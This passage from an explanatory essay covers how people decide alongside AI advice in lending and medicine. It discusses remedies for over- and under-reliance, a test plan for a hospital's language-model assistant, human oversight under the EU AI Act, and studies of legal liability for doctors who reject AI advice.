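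These figures count all correct decisions together, so they could hide a shift between bad loans and wrongful refusals. If a bad loan cost four times as much as a missed good one, the same theory would put the cut-off at 80%, and the bank would refuse many more sound applicants.

The specialists working with the AI also did worse than the AI alone. They had no information that added to the AI's score, so their best strategy was to follow it. Replacing the exact score with a coarse one raised their accuracy by 4 points and closed 40% of the gap to that ideal, which implies that they remained about 6 points short. The coarse score helped because it led specialists to follow an AI they could not improve on. When people do have extra information, hiding the difference between 51% and 99% makes it harder for them to decide when to overrule the AI. However, Agarwal's fact-checkers, who could search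 for evidence, did about as well with three levels as with the exact probability.

A third category of remedy can tell people when to examine a case more closely. In *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, Yang (2025) models a person who must spend resources to open a full review. The best advice in that model is coarse, but it is designed around the level of belief at which a review becomes worthwhile. It can group cases that a simple yes-or-no signal would separate.

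### Passing only some cases to people

Another remedy is to show advice only where it is likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people estimated risks, and a trained policy determined whether they saw an algorithm's prediction. The policy withheld about 79% of the predictions that were no better than the person's own first estimate. Like any filter, it also removed some useful advice, withholding about 35% of the predictions that were better (both figures calculated from the published shares). In the selective-prediction system for treatment decisions, withholding advice shifted errors towards false negatives.

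An organisation can also let the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. This division produced most of the gain in Agarwal's and Jain's experiments. It prevents people from wrongly overruling the machine on the cases it decides, or following bad advice on the cases they decide without its advice. There is little other direct evidence. Only three experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average advantage (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results in studies that divided the labour, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

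When a machine decides cases without human review, its high-confidence mistakes can become final. Someone should therefore check a random sample of these cases, including negative decisions. If a reviewer checks 300 cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The sample has to include enough cases from the groups and categories where an error would be most serious, because a random sample of 300 might contain only a few of them.

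People can also focus on the cases where they and the machine disagree. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending that used a procedure called structured disagreement. The procedure reduced false negatives (wrongly rejected applicants) without significantly increasing false positives (risky approvals). The researchers attribute the gains to correcting particular disputed cases, not to a change in overall approval standards. That would be an improvement in telling good applicants from bad ones, which is what a remedy should aim for. However, a non-significant increase in risky approvals might still matter to a lender if each one is expensive.

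### A test plan for a language-model assistant

Suppose a hospital wants doctors to consult a language-model assistant when deciding whether to refer patients for urgent tests. The hospital could randomly assign doctors and cases to four arrangements and also run the assistant alone on the same cases.

| Arrangement | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Doctor without the assistant | Both error rates without advice |
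| Doctor without the assistant, answering twice | How often doctors change their minds anyway |
| Doctor with the assistant, as in normal use | Both error rates with advice |
| Doctor answers, then sees the assistant's advice | Right answers turned wrong, and wrong answers turned right |
| Assistant alone | Whether the combination beats the better partner |

Normal use should be tested separately, because asking doctors for an answer before they see the advice is a forcing function and may change how they treat it. The hospital should also record whether doctors open the advice, since an average over everyone understates the effect on those who read it. In the earlier trial by Qazi's group, only about 70% of physicians opened it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In the test version, rejecting a suggestion should take no more work than accepting it. A version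 that shows evidence without a verdict is also worth comparing.

Most trials would be far too small to detect the error shift in the invented example. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the false negative rate from 30% to 5%, each group needs about 35 positive cases, which means about 350 cases per group at a base rate of 10%. For the same chance of detecting the rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 6%, each group needs about 8,200 negative cases, or about 9,100 cases in total. These figures assume that every decision is independent, and more cases are needed when each doctor judges many of them. A trial of a few hundred cases could therefore detect the benefit but find "no significant increase" in false positives even when there was a real increase. The hospital should decide beforehand how large an increase it could tolerate and make the trial big enough to rule that out.

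Realistic error rates create a similar difficulty. If the assistant is wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 decisions include only 50 with wrong advice, and in some of those the doctor would have been wrong anyway. The hospital could add more cases in which the assistant made real mistakes, then weight the results to match its normal error rate. But doctors who see errors often may become unusually suspicious of the advice. A second, longer run with errors at their normal rate would show whether doctors check less after the assistant has been right for weeks.

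The hospital should report both error rates for each important group of patients, not just overall accuracy. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, a random sample has to be ten times as large to estimate that group's rates as precisely as the overall ones, so it may be better to include extra patients from that group. The people using the assistant can also differ in how much they benefit. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, male and female specialists did about equally well without AI, but the men gained nearly four times as much from it.

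More referrals also mean more work for the clinic that does the tests. In the invented example, the person refers 115 of 1,000 cases alone and 149 with advice. Of the 34 extra cases, 25 are true positives, which is a good yield. But if the clinic has room for only 115 patients, the other 34 have to wait, and the delay may cancel part of the benefit. A trial that stops at the doctor's decision can't detect this, so trials should follow patients through their tests.

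Finally, the hospital has to repeat the test when the model changes. An update could raise the assistant's sensitivity from 60% to 90% while lowering its specificity from 99% to 97%. In 1,000 cases with a base rate of 10%, its own errors would fall from 49 to 37, but its false positives would triple from 9 to 27. Doctors who had learned to trust its rare alarms would then follow more false ones. The hospital could detect such a change by running a fixed, private set of cases through each new version, which takes little effort. If the mix of errors has changed, the hospital also needs to test doctors with the new version, because the earlier results measured how they responded to the old one.

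### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on a system, and requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

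Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed the AI's mistakes but still copied some of them. Article 14 also has no equivalent provision about rejecting good advice, even though this caused more errors than following bad advice among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, Chanda's physicians and Guo's pathologists. A provider could comply with the wording by adding a warning that makes people reject more advice, both good and bad.

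In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring a human overseer can then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to a front-line worker. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

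Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping. Colorado's social workers seem to have used a risk score well, and the judge in Wisconsin was probably right to be more lenient than the recommendations. But both conclusions came from randomised trials, the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. A legal duty to test the person and the system together would do more than a duty to keep people aware.

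### Liability for rejecting advice

Oversight rules allow people to overrule a machine, but doing so may expose them to legal liability. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in two hypothetical cases against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

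If a yes means calling the scan abnormal, such a penalty pushes radiologists towards false positives. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad for a radiologist as a false alarm, so she says yes above a risk of 10%. If a miss becomes worse for her in proportion to her chance of losing in court, which rises from 50% to 72.9%, her threshold after an AI alarm falls to about 7%. This shift is in addition to any change in her estimate of the patient's risk. McLaughlin and Spiess's model uses the same mechanism, and Albright's findings about Kentucky judges suggest that recommendations can also make a mistake less damaging to the person who makes it. Radiologists who accept a false all-clear may get similar protection, since the figure was lower when the AI agreed (50% against 56%), but that gap is small enough to be chance.

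In every version of these cases, the radiologist had missed an abnormality and the patient was harmed, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would judge a false alarm. A patient who has an unnecessary scan is much less likely to sue, so a radiologist who defers to a false alarm faces little legal risk. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and says that patients and the health system pay for the extra tests.

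A similar pattern appears outside radiology and the United States. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German adults and physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, after the physician had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. They then rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.

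| Average rating by US adults | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Physician gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Physician gave the non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whether the patient received a standard or non-standard dose, the decision was rated 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between accepting and rejecting the same advice. In all three samples, accepting advice to give standard care seemed more reasonable than rejecting it, while accepting and rejecting non-standard advice seemed about equally reasonable. German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries, so German physicians' ratings matter most for them. These physicians also rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03).

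Two changes reduced the penalty in radiology. The first was telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes. The second was having the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The study can't separate the effect of reading first from that of reading twice. Still, a hospital might have a reason to make radiologists commit to an answer before seeing the AI's result, even if this doesn't improve their judgment, because they would have less to fear from dismissing a false alarm. But the second reading takes time that many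 departments lack.

In all of these studies, individuals judged short written cases without lawyers or deliberation, and few real precedents exist. The results are better evidence of how people assign blame than of how often doctors would lose lawsuits. None of the studies measured whether doctors change their decisions in response to the risk of blame.

*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients. The wording of such laws could affect which errors doctors make. A law that protected doctors who followed wrong advice, but not those who reasonably rejected advice that turned out to be right, would give doctors even more reason to follow the machine against their own judgment.
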